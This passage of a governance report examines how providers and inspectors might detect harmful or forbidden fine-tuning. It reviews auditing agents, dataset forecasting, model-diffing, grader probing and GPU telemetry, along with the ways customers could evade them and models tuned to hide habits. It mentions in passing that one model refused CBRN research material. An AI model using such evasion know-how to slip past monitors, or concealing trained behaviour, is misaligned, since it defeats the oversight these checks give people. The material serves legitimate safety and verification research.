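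| Questions and answers on battlefield medicine | Violence, which at OpenAI includes depictions of injury | Possibly | Probably not |
| Examples for a classifier that has to recognize violent text | Violence | Yes, in one case on Azure | No |

By these estimates, the check is more likely to flag the army medic than the drone maker. The drone maker's model finds armored vehicles but outputs only coordinates, which don't depict anything. The simulated conversation probably wouldn't catch it either, because a test meant to provoke hateful or violent replies is unlikely to include an aerial photograph.

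OpenAI's "illicit" category comes closest to an inspector's concerns. It covers instructions for illicit acts, and OpenAI's example is advice on how to shoplift. A dataset of recipes for nerve agents would presumably fail this check, so the existing checks are already useful against some prohibited uses. But an army that trains its own targeting model usually breaks no domestic law, even if its government has signed a treaty that prohibits such training.

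OpenAI defines its "advice", "sensitive" and "highly-sensitive" categories as content of that kind that violates its policies, so what they cover depends on what the policies forbid. In principle, OpenAI or Microsoft could also add a category for fire-control dialogues without building a new system, because the software already searches a file for particular content, compares the result with a threshold and stops the job. The company would need a classifier for the new content, and how many harmful jobs that classifier would miss is a separate question.

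A ban on use would still be hard to enforce this way, as the last row of the table illustrates. *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI* (Ayala, 2025), a customer's question on Microsoft's support forum, describes a job that the data check refused with the message "violence (70)", which probably means 70 flagged lines. The organization was building a classifier, a model that sorts material into categories, and Ayala explained that the flagged lines were essential to it.

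Ayala doesn't say what the classifier was for, but a company that wants to catch violent threats on its website would have the same problem, because a classifier learns to recognize threats from examples of them. The screening software flagged the text as violent, probably correctly, but the topic doesn't show why the customer wanted the text. Ayala's organization already had permission to change its content filters, but the job still failed because that permission didn't cover training data.

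AWS acknowledges in *This content has been blocked by our content filters on Amazon Bedrock*, a guide for government customers, that safety mechanisms "can't distinguish between malicious intent and legitimate business need". The guide's examples are police analysts reading threats, health workers processing notes from crisis interventions, and moderators handling user reports. The guide covers refusals by models in use, but the same reasoning applies to training files.

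Providers rely partly on finding out who the customer is. According to AWS's *Amazon Nova now supports the customization of content moderation settings* (2025), organizations with an approved business use can adjust how Nova Lite and Nova Pro treat sensitive content, but they cannot change the protections for children and privacy. Bedrock customers can fine-tune both models.

To get that approval, an organization presumably has to explain what it wants the model for. The application could be more informative to an inspector than the dataset, because it states a purpose that someone at AWS has considered. But a weapons developer whose data doesn't trigger the filters would have no reason to apply.

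### Why confidentiality sells

Customers often fine-tune on confidential data that they can't get elsewhere, such as claims files, medical notes or the source code of an unreleased product. The tuned model is sensitive too. AWS's *Encryption of custom models* warns that a tuned model can repeat parts of its training data in its answers. Someone who obtained an insurer's tuned model might be able to extract policyholders' names from it.

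Providers therefore compete on how little they can see or share. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock security, privacy, and responsible AI* advertises that data "remains completely secure and private". OpenAI promises business customers that their custom models are theirs alone to use. A provider that announced its staff would read training files for an international inspector would give up some of the privacy it sells.

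In 2026, Anthropic began requiring business customers using two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to let it keep their data for 30 days. According to Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative*, Anthropic conceded in a risk report that this would be unpopular, but considered it essential for detecting attacks spread over many requests. A hacker might ask about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in another, and each conversation would look harmless alone. The same reasoning applies to a customer who splits a suspicious dataset across several fine-tuning jobs.

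The security firm Securosis complained that the retention rules undermined a main reason for buying Anthropic's models through Bedrock. It objected in part that Anthropic could now read customers' inputs and outputs. That claim conflicts with AWS's current statement that it shares nothing with model makers.

OpenAI responded by previewing a competing offer, Private Safety Processing, in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (August 19, 2026). The system searches for misuse across related interactions while preserving zero data retention. Axios reported in *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) that it sends OpenAI a narrowly defined safety signal without exposing the underlying prompts or responses.

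Providers set confidentiality aside when they consider the material serious enough. If OpenAI detects possible child sexual abuse in an image sent to a model, it keeps the image for manual review even if the customer has zero data retention. This is a useful precedent for an inspector, but it works because such images are illegal regardless of who has them or why, whereas a picture of an armored vehicle is legal almost everywhere.

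OpenAI also reserves the right to withdraw zero data retention from particular customers when it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. It may then store content that its classifiers flag and have people read it. But it commits to notifying those customers in writing beforehand, so someone training a forbidden model would have time to stop or move the work.

### What customer-held keys prevent

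Encryption makes a file unreadable to anyone without the right key. Many providers, including Microsoft, Google Cloud and AWS, let customers manage their own encryption keys for fine-tuning, and OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* advertises a similar feature for businesses. Even with customer-managed keys, the training process itself remains open to inspection.

On Bedrock, as AWS describes it, the arrangement works like this:

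1. The customer creates a key in AWS's key service and sets rules for who may use it.
2. When the customer starts a fine-tuning job with that key, Bedrock gets a "grant", a permission to use the key that normally lasts as long as the tuned model does.
3. Bedrock uses the grant to create a second key, encrypts the tuned model with it, and stores the model in storage that AWS controls. The customer's key protects the second key.
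4. When Bedrock needs the model, it asks the key service to unlock the second key.
5. If the customer withdraws the grant or changes the rules, Bedrock can no longer open the model.

After the last step, AWS would still have the stored file but couldn't run or test the model. An inspector with a court order for AWS would get a file that nobody at the company could read through Bedrock. The training data might also be gone, because it sits in the customer's own storage during the job and Bedrock keeps no copy afterward.

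The keys may also make it hard to inspect a model secretly. Customers can log the requests that Bedrock sends to the key service. If AWS opened a suspect's stored model for an inspector through that service, the request and its time would presumably appear in the suspect's own log.

However, the key does not prevent screening while the job runs, because a data check can read the file when Bedrock decrypts it for training. The key also does not prevent model testing while the grant is active, because the service has to open the model to run it.

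Private Safety Processing applies the same principle to queries. Help Net Security's *OpenAI previews privacy-focused system for detecting AI misuse* reported that customers could keep the content on their own infrastructure, or eventually on OpenAI's under keys that the customers control. The keys keep OpenAI's staff from reading the content. In both versions, automated systems can still examine it for misuse and report a limited result.

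OpenAI doesn't offer this system for fine-tuning jobs, but Microsoft's fine-tuning check produces something similar, a one-word verdict with none of the customer's data attached. An inspector could ask for a verdict on something else, such as whether a file contains fire-control dialogues. The check would have to run during the job, because a month later the customer might have deleted the data and withdrawn the key.

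## How well screening and testing detect harmful fine-tuning

A check helps an inspector only if it flags most harmful fine-tuning jobs and passes most harmless ones. The detection rate is the share of harmful jobs it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless jobs it flags. OpenAI and Microsoft give neither rate for their own checks in their customer guides, so the evidence comes from researchers who built and tested checks.

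Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024) reports that data can pass a content filter and still weaken a model's safeguards, the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests. Later work therefore looks at more than the uploaded file. In the most thorough test, an AI auditor caught a little over half of the harmful fine-tuning jobs with very few false alarms. But the auditor was looking for weakened safeguards, so it could miss a model that was adapted for weapons work and still has good safeguards.

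### An AI auditor with the data and both models

Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 the job of auditing fine-tuning jobs. Schulman was at Thinking Machines and Carlini at Anthropic, and the auditor works only with things that a hosted service already holds. It could use up to six tools, in any order and as often as it liked:

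- read individual lines of the training file
- get a summary of the whole file, which a cheaper model writes 100 examples at a time
- put the same question to the base model and the tuned model
- run a standard benchmark of 330 harmful requests and count how many the model answers
- run the same benchmark with the requests adapted to what the training file contains
- write and run Python code

At the end, the auditor gives the job a risk score from 0 to 10. The provider chooses a threshold and treats every job at or above it as harmful.

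Egler and colleagues tested this on 13 models they had fine-tuned from GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's service. Eight were harmful, built with methods from earlier research, and all eight had got past the existing checks. The other five were harmless, trained on general instructions, ordinary assistant conversations, questions about proteins and disease, text in Kashmiri, and examples of insecure code written for teaching. The auditor examined each model 20 times with each set of tools, or 160 audits of harmful models and 100 of harmless ones per set.

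| What the auditor could use | Detected at 0% false positives | Detected at 1% | Detected at 5% | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard benchmark | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% | 0.761 |
| Questions to both models | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% | 0.563 |
| Dataset | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% | 0.849 |
| Dataset and questions | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% | 0.788 |
| Dataset, questions, standard benchmark | 1.9% | 35.6% | 58.8% | 0.849 |
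| Dataset, questions, adapted benchmark | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% | 0.865 |
| Dataset, questions, adapted benchmark, summary | 0% | 4.2% | 59.5% | 0.811 |
| All of these and Python | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% | 0.811 |

AUROC, in the last column, is the chance that a randomly chosen audit of a harmful model gets a higher score than a randomly chosen audit of a harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

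At a false-positive rate of 1 percent, the auditor detected 19.4 percent of harmful jobs using only the standard benchmark, 23.1 percent using only the dataset, and 56.2 percent using all its tools. The benchmark misses many harmful jobs because some of the harmful models refuse ordinary harmful requests and comply only with requests that resemble their training data. The dataset is hard to judge by itself because no single line looks dangerous. When the auditor has both, it can form a suspicion from the dataset and test it on the tuned model. It can then compare the result with the base model's response. If the base model refuses a request that the tuned model answers, the fine-tuning is probably the cause.

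This is good evidence that providers of hosted fine-tuning are well placed to detect harmful fine-tuning. They have the training file, the tuned model and the base model, and using them together more than doubled the detection rate. Someone with only a tuned model from a confiscated laptop, or only a leaked training file, lacks that advantage.

More tools didn't always help, though. When the auditor had the dataset, also letting it ask questions lowered the detection rate from 23.1 to 20.3 percent. When it had the adapted benchmark, adding the file summary lowered the rate from 47.7 to 4.2 percent, and then adding Python raised it to 56.2 percent. The drops occurred mainly because a better-equipped auditor also finds more wrong with harmless models. The Kashmiri model, for example, sometimes answered requests it should have refused, though not very coherently, and an auditor that can tailor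 its questions is more likely to discover this. Each discovery raises a harmless job's score, so the provider has to set a higher threshold and misses more harmful jobs.

The swings also reflect how few harmless audits there were. With only 100, a false-positive rate of 1 percent means one false alarm. With all tools, a threshold of 9 catches 90 of the 160 harmful audits, which is the 56.2 percent that Egler and colleagues headline, and wrongly flags one harmless audit. Raising the threshold to 10 removes that false alarm but catches only 10 harmful audits, or 6.2 percent. Measured by AUROC, auditing with all tools ranks jobs slightly worse than auditing with the dataset alone.

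The same study tested another arrangement, which might suit an inspector who must avoid accusing an innocent company. Ten auditors separately examined a job using only the dataset and the models' answers to their questions. An eleventh read their reports, investigated further and gave the final score. This group detected 49.4 percent of harmful jobs with no false positives, compared with 5.6 percent for a single auditor with the same tools. Single auditors sometimes fixate on an odd example, and a second look seems to correct for that.

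These figures have several limits. Five harmless jobs are a small sample of what customers upload, and auditing each one 20 times measures the auditor's consistency, not how it would handle other harmless jobs. The 56 percent detection rate is an average over eight very different harmful jobs. The auditor caught each of them some of the time, but a provider that mostly received the difficult kinds would catch a much smaller share. All 13 models came from supervised fine-tuning, and the main results come from one auditing model. In a comparison where the auditor had only the dataset and questions, OpenAI's o3 detected 16.6 percent of harmful jobs and Sonnet 4 detected 20.3 percent, at the same false-positive rate.

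Both of those models are old, and a current one would presumably find more. That may not solve the problem with harmless jobs, because a stronger auditor is also better at getting a bad answer out of a harmless model. Egler and colleagues acknowledge this as a limitation of how they framed the task.

Even a false-positive rate of 1 percent produces many false alarms when harmful jobs are rare. Suppose a service runs 10,000 jobs and 20 of them are harmful. At the study's rates, the auditor would flag about 11 of the 20 and about 100 of the other 9,980. A person would have to review all 111 flagged jobs to find the one in ten that were harmful, and the auditor would miss nine harmful jobs. This is a workable way to choose which datasets to review, but a flag alone would be a poor basis for accusing anyone.

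Cost isn't much of an obstacle. A basic audit, with the dataset and questions, took several minutes and cost about $1, while the average fine-tuning job in the study cost $120. But for a $5 job like Stanford's, one audit would add a fifth to the price, and the group of eleven audits would cost at least twice as much as the training.

### Predicting harm from the data

A provider would rather stop a harmful job before training than test the model afterwards, and several studies from 2026 look for better ways to detect harm from the dataset. *GradShield* (2026) scores each training example by how harmful it would be to train on, rather than how harmful its content is. The scores were generally higher for three harmful datasets than for two harmless ones. OpenAI's moderation scores, which measure the content itself, couldn't separate one of the harmful datasets from the harmless ones at all.

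*Follow the Gradient* (2026) uses each example's gradient, the direction in which training on that example would push the model's weights. Examples that look unrelated can push the weights the same way, so the method can trace a loss of safeguards to examples that look harmless. Processing a training dataset of 939,343 examples took about an hour on eight NVIDIA H100 GPUs. At that speed, a customer's file of 1,000 examples would take about four seconds.

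*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026), the largest of these studies, also shows most clearly how hard the task is. The researchers collected more than 5,000 questions about whether training a given model on a given dataset would make a particular failing, such as deception or flattery, significantly more common. They knew the answers because they had done the training, with 17 models and 32 datasets. They then asked AI models to predict the results of training the five strongest models on datasets that the forecasters hadn't seen.

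Simply showing the data to a leading model hardly worked. On a test set in which half the answers were yes, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was right 48.8 percent of the time and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was right 51.0 percent of the time, about as good as a coin. A more structured forecaster reached 69.7 percent, with an AUROC of 0.801. It combined four inputs:

1. how often this failing had appeared in earlier training runs
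2. how consistently the dataset pushes toward it, in the judgment of a model that explores the file with search tools
3. how strongly the dataset pushes toward misbehavior of any kind
4. how often the base model already shows the failing

The third input accounted for most of the method's performance and helped a classifier find problematic examples that OpenAI's fine-tuning filter had missed. But the practical benefit was uncertain. When Chen and colleagues removed the suspicious examples from UltraChat, a real collection of training conversations, the resulting models usually did better on multiple-choice questions about their behavior, but barely better in an open-ended audit. The method covers only supervised fine-tuning.

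A provider that relied on such forecasts would get about three answers in ten wrong on a balanced set of cases. That error rate is too high for refusing customers' jobs automatically, but it may be acceptable for choosing which tuned models to audit. It also suggests that testing after training is still necessary, even with newer models, because the effects of training remain hard to predict from the data.

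### Comparing the models without the data

The opposite approach ignores the training file and compares the base model with the tuned model. Customers can delete their data, but a provider that kept both models might still be able to reconstruct some of what the file contained.

*CANARY* (Parekh, 2026) runs 10 to 30 prompts through both models and subtracts one model's internal activity from the other's. It then filters out differences in style and uses the size of what remains as the score. In the main experiment, the score perfectly separated models tuned on clean data from models tuned on medical examples of which 1 percent gave harmful advice. The models' written answers showed no sign of the problem until the harmful share reached 7.5 percent. The main model had only half a billion parameters, and the largest of the four tested had two billion. On three of the four, the AUROC was at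 least 0.95 when 5 percent of the data was harmful.

Parekh also tuned the small model on a harmless legal persona. The score didn't change, and the AUROC stayed at about 0.5. This is good for a provider that doesn't want to flag law firms, but it should worry an inspector more, because the detector may also miss a forbidden specialty if the model's answers aren't harmful in the way it measures.

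Other methods can reveal the subject a model was tuned on. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared the internal activity of base and tuned models on random web text and found traces of the training in the differences. The traces for a model tuned on invented facts about cake baking included "culinary", even though the text had nothing to do with cooking. Across 33 tuned models, an AI investigator with access to these traces was more than twice as good at identifying the general subject of the training as one that could only chat with the models. It was over 30 times better at identifying specific details. The traces were much weaker when the training data was more varied, as it will be in many real fine-tuning jobs.

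Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, get better results on varied data, and they need only the models' outputs. For each possible next token *v* after a piece of text *x*, a model computes a score called a logit, and a higher logit makes the token more likely. The method uses the difference

Δ(*v*, *x*) = logit in the tuned model − logit in the base model

With the recommended settings, it works like this:

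1. Take 1,000 pieces of ordinary web text and stop at each of the first 30 tokens, which gives 30,000 places to compare the models.
2. At each place, list the 100 tokens with the largest Δ.
3. Count how often each token appears in the lists. The 100 most frequent ones are the model's fingerprint.

The hardest test used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that other researchers had trained to have 52 odd habits and then to hide them. One habit was adding chocolate to recipes where it doesn't belong. The fingerprint included "chocolate" and pointed to at least a third of the habits without anyone asking the model about them. *Reading the Finetuning Prior* (2026) also uses models' output probabilities, and recovers exact names and numbers from the training material. It mentions regulators among those who may need to find out what a model has learned without seeing its training data.

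These methods come closest to what an inspector needs. A model tuned on fire-control dialogues would probably have "azimuth" and "rounds" in its fingerprint, even if the customer had deleted the training file. But most of the test cases were built for research and had a strong, narrow theme. They were also language models, so it isn't clear how well the methods would work on a model that marks vehicles in pictures. If the customer had replaced "tracked vehicle" with "type 4" in the training data, the fingerprint might show little more than a bias toward the number four.

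Identifying a change is also easier than judging it. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) looks for tasks on which someone has deliberately corrupted a tuned model by comparing its answers with the base model's on a prepared list of tasks. According to the paper, changes from ordinary fine-tuning are hard to tell from planted ones. The method can also miss tasks that aren't on the list. An inspector could presumably include correcting artillery fire on the list, but the result would depend on whether the inspector had thought of the right tasks.

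### Probing the grader in reinforcement fine-tuning

Reading the dataset helps less in reinforcement fine-tuning, especially on Tinker, where the provider never sees the customer's grader. *Bait* (Huang, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) shows that a provider can still learn something about the grader by sending it test answers.

Suppose the model writes 24 answers to a prompt. The provider secretly replaces six of them with plainly harmful answers, written by a model that it keeps for this purpose, and sends all 24 to the customer for scoring. It then calculates

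δ = average score of the planted answers − average score of the model's own answers

If the planted answers average 8 and the others average 1, δ is +7, so the grader is rewarding harm. The provider then reverses the scores for that prompt, and training pushes the model away from harmful answers. Tinker customers normally send back scores with the average already subtracted, but this doesn't change δ.

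Huang and colleagues tried the method on their own system because Tinker doesn't let outsiders change how it generates answers. When the grader rewarded harm, the check missed less than 10 percent of the groups of answers. In the standard experiment, a fifth of the prompts were harmful and the rest came from a number game. The tuned model's harmfulness score rose from 6.75 to 28.6 out of 100 without the check but ended at 6.8 with it, and the model learned the game just as well. The check protected less well when the harmless task was shopping on a simulated website, where the score reached 22, compared with 61.1 without the check. A customer who knew about the check and tried to get around it could raise the share of missed groups to about 30 percent, but the model didn't become noticeably more harmful.

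The false-positive rate was as high as 75 percent early in training, when the model failed at almost everything. Its own answers to harmless prompts scored 0, as did the planted answers, and the method treats a tie as suspicious. These false positives do the customer no harm, because reversing a row of zeros changes nothing, and the rate fell as the model improved. But a log that included the ties would badly mislead an inspector.

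The experiments used small models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The check added about 4 percent to training time but needed 47 percent more GPU memory, mainly to run the second model.

A provider could use the same method to test for other things. For the supply-route dataset, it could submit two equally fast plans, one of them along an exposed mountain road, and see whether the grader gives the riskier plan a lower score. The provider would need to suspect something first to know which answers to submit. Even then, the scores would be as consistent with an aid convoy as with an army.

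### Lost safeguards and forbidden skills

Nearly all the detection rates above measure whether fine-tuning has made a model misbehave. Egler and colleagues told their auditor to base its score on questions such as whether the tuned model refuses harmful requests, gives replies that could do real harm, or responds harmfully to innocent questions. A score of 0 to 2 means the model kept its safeguards in every situation.

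Suppose this auditor examines the contractor's model that finds armored vehicles for an attack drone. It reads some lines of the file and sees pictures with outlines. It asks the tuned model how to build a bomb, and the model refuses, just as the base model did. The auditor gives the job a 1, which is correct under its instructions, and the targeting model goes into the drone. The 56.2 percent detection rate doesn't measure how often the auditor would catch such a job, because it wasn't looking for this kind of harm.

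The supply-route model would probably also pass. The fire-control model might not, because it has learned to answer requests to shell a position, and the auditor could well consider those answers harmful. But the auditor would then object to the video-game studio's model for the same reason.

Testing might also flag a weapons model by accident. Stanford HAI's researchers found that even popular, harmless datasets weakened safeguards to some extent, so a model tuned on radar manuals could start answering questions that it used to refuse. This wouldn't help an inspector much, because fine-tuning also weakens the safeguards of civilian models, such as the one tuned on Kashmiri.

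The auditor can also misjudge technical data. It often gave the harmless protein model a high risk score because it misjudged the data as teaching false medical information. Military engineering would give it many more opportunities for error, both in flagging harmless models and in missing harmful ones. Egler and colleagues also had to use Sonnet 4 instead of the larger Claude Opus 4, because the safeguards on Opus made it refuse to handle material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An inspector's auditor would need an exemption from such safeguards.

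The tools could instead be used to test what the tuned model can do that the base model can't. A provider could show both models 1,000 aerial pictures containing armored vehicles. If the base model found 300 of the vehicles and the tuned model found 850, the customer had clearly trained for that skill, whatever the labels in the file were called. The method of Kocher and colleagues could suggest which skills to test. This kind of testing requires good test questions for every forbidden skill, and it would also flag the firm that counts excavators for investors if its model turned out to be good at spotting tanks.

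None of these studies measured how often any method would catch a forbidden military specialty. A test that tuned another 13 models and audited each one 20 times with the basic tools would cost about $1,800 at the prices Egler and colleagues paid. Choosing the harmless models would be harder. They would have to include the civilian models most similar to the forbidden ones, such as the game studio's and the excavator counter's, and somebody would first have to decide whether the rule allows each one.

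## What a company that rents out GPUs can see

The methods described so far for auditing a fine-tuning job require the training data, the tuned model or at least the customer's scores. A company that only rents out GPUs normally has none of these. It knows who pays, which machines they use and for how long, and it can measure how hard the machines are working. Research from 2026 suggests that such a company could usually tell when a customer is training a model, but not what the model is for.

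### What the customer rents

A rented GPU comes inside a computer. Some companies rent out the whole physical machine, which the industry calls bare metal. Others rent out virtual machines, which a program called a hypervisor creates on the physical machine. SemiAnalysis' *ClusterMAX 2.0*, a rating of GPU clouds, describes CoreWeave as a bare-metal company, while Nebius and Crusoe use virtual machines, which start faster and make it easier to attach and resize storage.

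The customer decides what runs on a rented machine. CoreWeave's *Shared Responsibility Model* makes customers responsible for their own software and data, while CoreWeave looks after the buildings, electricity, GPUs, storage and network.

Suppose the contractor who wants a model to find armored vehicles rents a machine for an afternoon. The contractor downloads an open-weight model, uploads the 2,000 aerial pictures, runs the training program, copies the adapter off the machine and deletes the rest. The rental company never needs to know what any of these files contain.

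Large customers often limit the rental company's access further. Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt (2026), in *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security*, report that leading AI labs take bare-metal clusters and generally give the companies operating them read-only access. (A neocloud is a cloud company that specializes in GPUs.)

### What the rental company knows

*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), which proposes cloud companies as intermediaries for regulators, draws on interviews with providers and on their privacy policies to list what they know about customers:

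| Type of record | Examples | Does the company have it? | Could a customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Name, billing address, card details, IP addresses, times of access | Yes | Yes, much of it |
| Billing | Number and type of GPUs, hours of use | Yes | Hardly |
| Cluster | Power draw, traffic between machines | Yes | Partly, by running the job differently, which probably slows it down |
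| Single machine | How busy the GPU's cores and memory are | At some companies | Partly, in the same way |
| Job | Code, training data, settings | No | Not applicable |

Cloud companies also commonly charge for storage and for data that leaves their network, so they know those volumes too. But the last row of the table contains everything that would identify the base model, the data and the training objective.

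Billing records are the hardest to falsify, because a customer can't use eight GPUs while paying for one. Customer records can contain little information. AWS (2026) requires a valid email address and form of payment for an account, which is roughly as much as Tinker may know about someone who works alone.

### Three barriers to looking inside

Three things can stop a rental company from seeing what the machines it owns are doing. They differ in who can remove them.

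In its customer agreement, last updated on June 1, 2026, AWS promises not to access or use customers' content except as necessary to provide its services or to comply with the law or a binding government order. It also promises to tell the customer about such an order unless that would be illegal. Such promises are standard among large cloud providers. Under them, AWS may not look through customers' files out of curiosity or as a favor to an inspector, but a court can override them. An international inspector without legal powers would need help from a national government.

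Privacy law protects some training data much better than other data. *Governing Through the Cloud* points out that laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation protect information about people and usually put fewer limits on information about companies. The regulation would cover the insurance office's letters, because they contain policyholders' names, but it would give little protection to pictures of tanks.

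AWS promises "zero operator access" for its rental machines, as it does for Bedrock, meaning that its own staff cannot get at customers' data. The machines run on a combination of hardware and software called Nitro. According to AWS, nobody can log in to the underlying computers, read the memory of a customer's machine or read the encrypted disks attached to it. Maintenance staff can use only a limited set of logged commands, none of which gives access to customers' data.

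As a result, AWS engineers may be unable to diagnose a rare fault on the affected machine and may have to reproduce it with the customer on separate test hardware.

The lock-out is widely used. AWS introduced Nitro in 2017 and now uses it for all modern machines in EC2, its rental service. AWSInsider (2024) reported that the protection covers machines with GPUs, and AWS (2026) has written the protection into its service terms. The outside evidence comes from NCC Group, a security firm that AWS hired in late 2022 to review the design. *Public Report* (Redford, 2023) introduces the results.

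Under a court order, AWS could hand over the account and billing records and shut the machine down, but by its own description it has no means of reading the machine's memory. To read it, AWS would first have to change the design, which would take time and affect the security it sells to its other customers.

Smaller clouds may offer much less protection. Nanos and colleagues tested 25 providers between April and July 2026 and found several serious failures to isolate customers from one another. The exposed information belonged to banks, universities, AI labs and, in one case, a national intelligence agency. The providers have fixed the problems or confirmed that they have. Still, a company that has trouble keeping its customers out of each other's machines probably hasn't blocked its own staff from accessing them either.

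**Confidential computing.** Cloud companies have long encrypted data on disks and while it travels over networks. But a processor normally has to decrypt the data to work on it, and someone with control of the machine can then read it in memory. Confidential computing closes that gap:

1. The processor and GPU set up a protected area that the rest of the machine can't read.
2. The hardware produces a signed report on what is running in that area. This step is called attestation.
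3. The customer's software checks the report and releases the data, or the key to it, only if everything is as expected.
4. The hardware encrypts whatever leaves the protected area, including data traveling between the processor and the GPU.

Microsoft describes confidential computing as protection against cloud operators, malicious administrators and the hypervisor. The customer mainly has to trust the companies that made the chips, rather than AWS's design as with Nitro.

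Customers can buy confidential computing for GPUs. Google Cloud's *From clicks to clusters* announces the general release of confidential machines with NVIDIA's H100, and Google Cloud also offers them with the newer RTX PRO 6000. NVIDIA supports confidential machines with a single B200, one of its more powerful data-center GPUs, and has a related protected mode for systems with eight H100s. But customers have to choose confidential computing, and there are no good public figures on how many do. In 2026 it is best described as widely available, while contractual limits are nearly universal and AWS locks out its staff by default.

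Confidential computing can also make hosted fine-tuning harder to inspect. NVIDIA advertises a protected environment for Google's Gemini models in which prompts and fine-tuning data stay encrypted. If that environment contained no screening software, a provider could run a closed model for a customer without being able to read the customer's training file.

The same technology might help an inspector. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests that customers could use it to prove specific facts about a job to a cloud company or regulator while keeping their code and data secret. For example, the hardware could certify that an agreed program had searched a training file for fire-control dialogues and found none. But this would require the customer's cooperation, and a customer with something to hide could rent a machine without it.

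### Platforms that run the customer's own code

Providers of managed training platforms, such as Google's Vertex AI Training Clusters and part of Amazon's SageMaker, can see slightly more than a GPU rental company because they start and run the customer's program themselves.

To start a job on SageMaker, the customer gives AWS the training program's settings and the locations of the training data and the container that holds the program (AWS's *How Amazon SageMaker Provides Training Information*). SageMaker also logs anything the program prints (AWS's *Logging and monitoring*). Training programs commonly print the loss every few steps, and sometimes the name of the base model.

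These records could reveal what the contractor is doing. The request might list a well-known vision model and a folder called "armored-vehicles", and the log might show how many of the vehicles the model can find. But the contractor could just as easily call the folder "data1", put the settings inside the container and print nothing to the log, and SageMaker would still run the job.

A hosted fine-tuning service has to be able to parse the customer's data, but on rented GPUs only the customer's program does, so the file can be in any format, including one the customer invented. AWS's promise not to access content applies here too.

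AWS's platform collects better information about the hardware than many rental companies do. It can record measurements once a second, but keeps them at that resolution for only three hours. Customers who want to find out why a job is slow can have measurements taken ten times a second and store them indefinitely.

### Three hours on one GPU

A substantial fine-tuning job can also take about three hours. Suppose a customer tunes a model with 70 billion weights on 10 million tokens, or about 7.5 million words of English.

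The usual estimate of the work starts with a single token. To process it, the model uses each weight in roughly one multiplication and one addition, so this forward pass takes two operations per weight. Training also needs a backward pass, which calculates how each weight should change. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, as Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, explain. That makes six operations per weight per token:

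6 × 70 billion × 10 million = 4.2 × 10¹⁸ operations

If a modern GPU sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, it would finish one pass through the data in 10,500 seconds, just under three hours. Training an adapter takes somewhat less computation because the GPU doesn't have to work out changes to the fixed weights, so three passes would take at most about nine hours.

The job can also fit in one GPU's memory. At two bytes per weight, the model takes up 140 gigabytes, and a B200 has 192, which should leave enough room to train an adapter. NVIDIA's limit of one B200 per confidential machine would therefore allow this job, though it would rule out training a leading model from scratch.

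From October 2023 to January 2025, the US government required developers to report training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations. That is about 24 million times as much computation as the fine-tuning job, and it would take the same GPU almost 8,000 years. The customer would need 240 trillion tokens of training data to reach the threshold by tuning this model.

The rental company's records would show one GPU in use for an afternoon. They might also show 140 gigabytes coming in at the start and a few hundred megabytes going out at the end, which would fit a customer who downloaded a large model and took away an adapter. This is a useful hint, but a customer who downloaded a model to test it and saved the results could produce a similar pattern.

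### Telling training from other work

A rental company could learn more by measuring what the GPU does during those hours. Running a finished model (inference) requires only forward passes. Training repeats a cycle of forward pass, backward pass and weight update, and each phase uses the GPU differently. The weight update, for example, mostly moves numbers in and out of memory, so the GPU briefly draws less power.

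Several studies from 2026 tried to detect this cycle without reading any code or data. Rahman and Tajdari used counters built into NVIDIA's GPUs, which report temperature, power, memory use and other measurements. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) used a sensor clamped around the power cables of a single H200 GPU. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) used the same type of sensor to check whether a GPU was doing only the work its operator had declared. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated a power meter for a whole data center.

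| Study | What it measured | How well it recognized training |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine counters, read once a second, on nine types of GPU | 98.2% accuracy, with 3.1% false positives |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current supplied to one GPU, in five-second recordings | 97% accuracy in separating training, inference and non-AI work |
| Kimpson | Current supplied to one GPU, over 23.4 hours | At least 99.9% of five-second windows with undeclared training flagged |
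| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated power of a data center, in five-minute windows | At least 96% of openly run training detected, with 1% false alarms |

These results are much better than those for finding harmful datasets, but the task is easier. Rahman and Tajdari ran 1,404 jobs, including scientific simulations, video processing and cryptocurrency mining. Their classifier also worked on types of GPU it wasn't trained on, with an accuracy of at least 99.4 percent on each. *Governing Through the Cloud* cites an earlier study that reached 95 percent accuracy on a related task, telling ten kinds of AI model apart, and warns that even a 5 percent error rate might be too high if each error meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. At Rahman and Tajdari's rate, 1,000 checks of machines that weren't training anything would still produce about 31 false alarms.

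The counters are the cheapest option because the GPUs already have them. But software has to read them, and Gargiulo and Kulp point out that whoever controls that software can forge the readings. Rahman and Tajdari assume that the cloud company controls the underlying computer. On a bare-metal machine the customer runs the operating system, so this assumption may fail for the largest customers.

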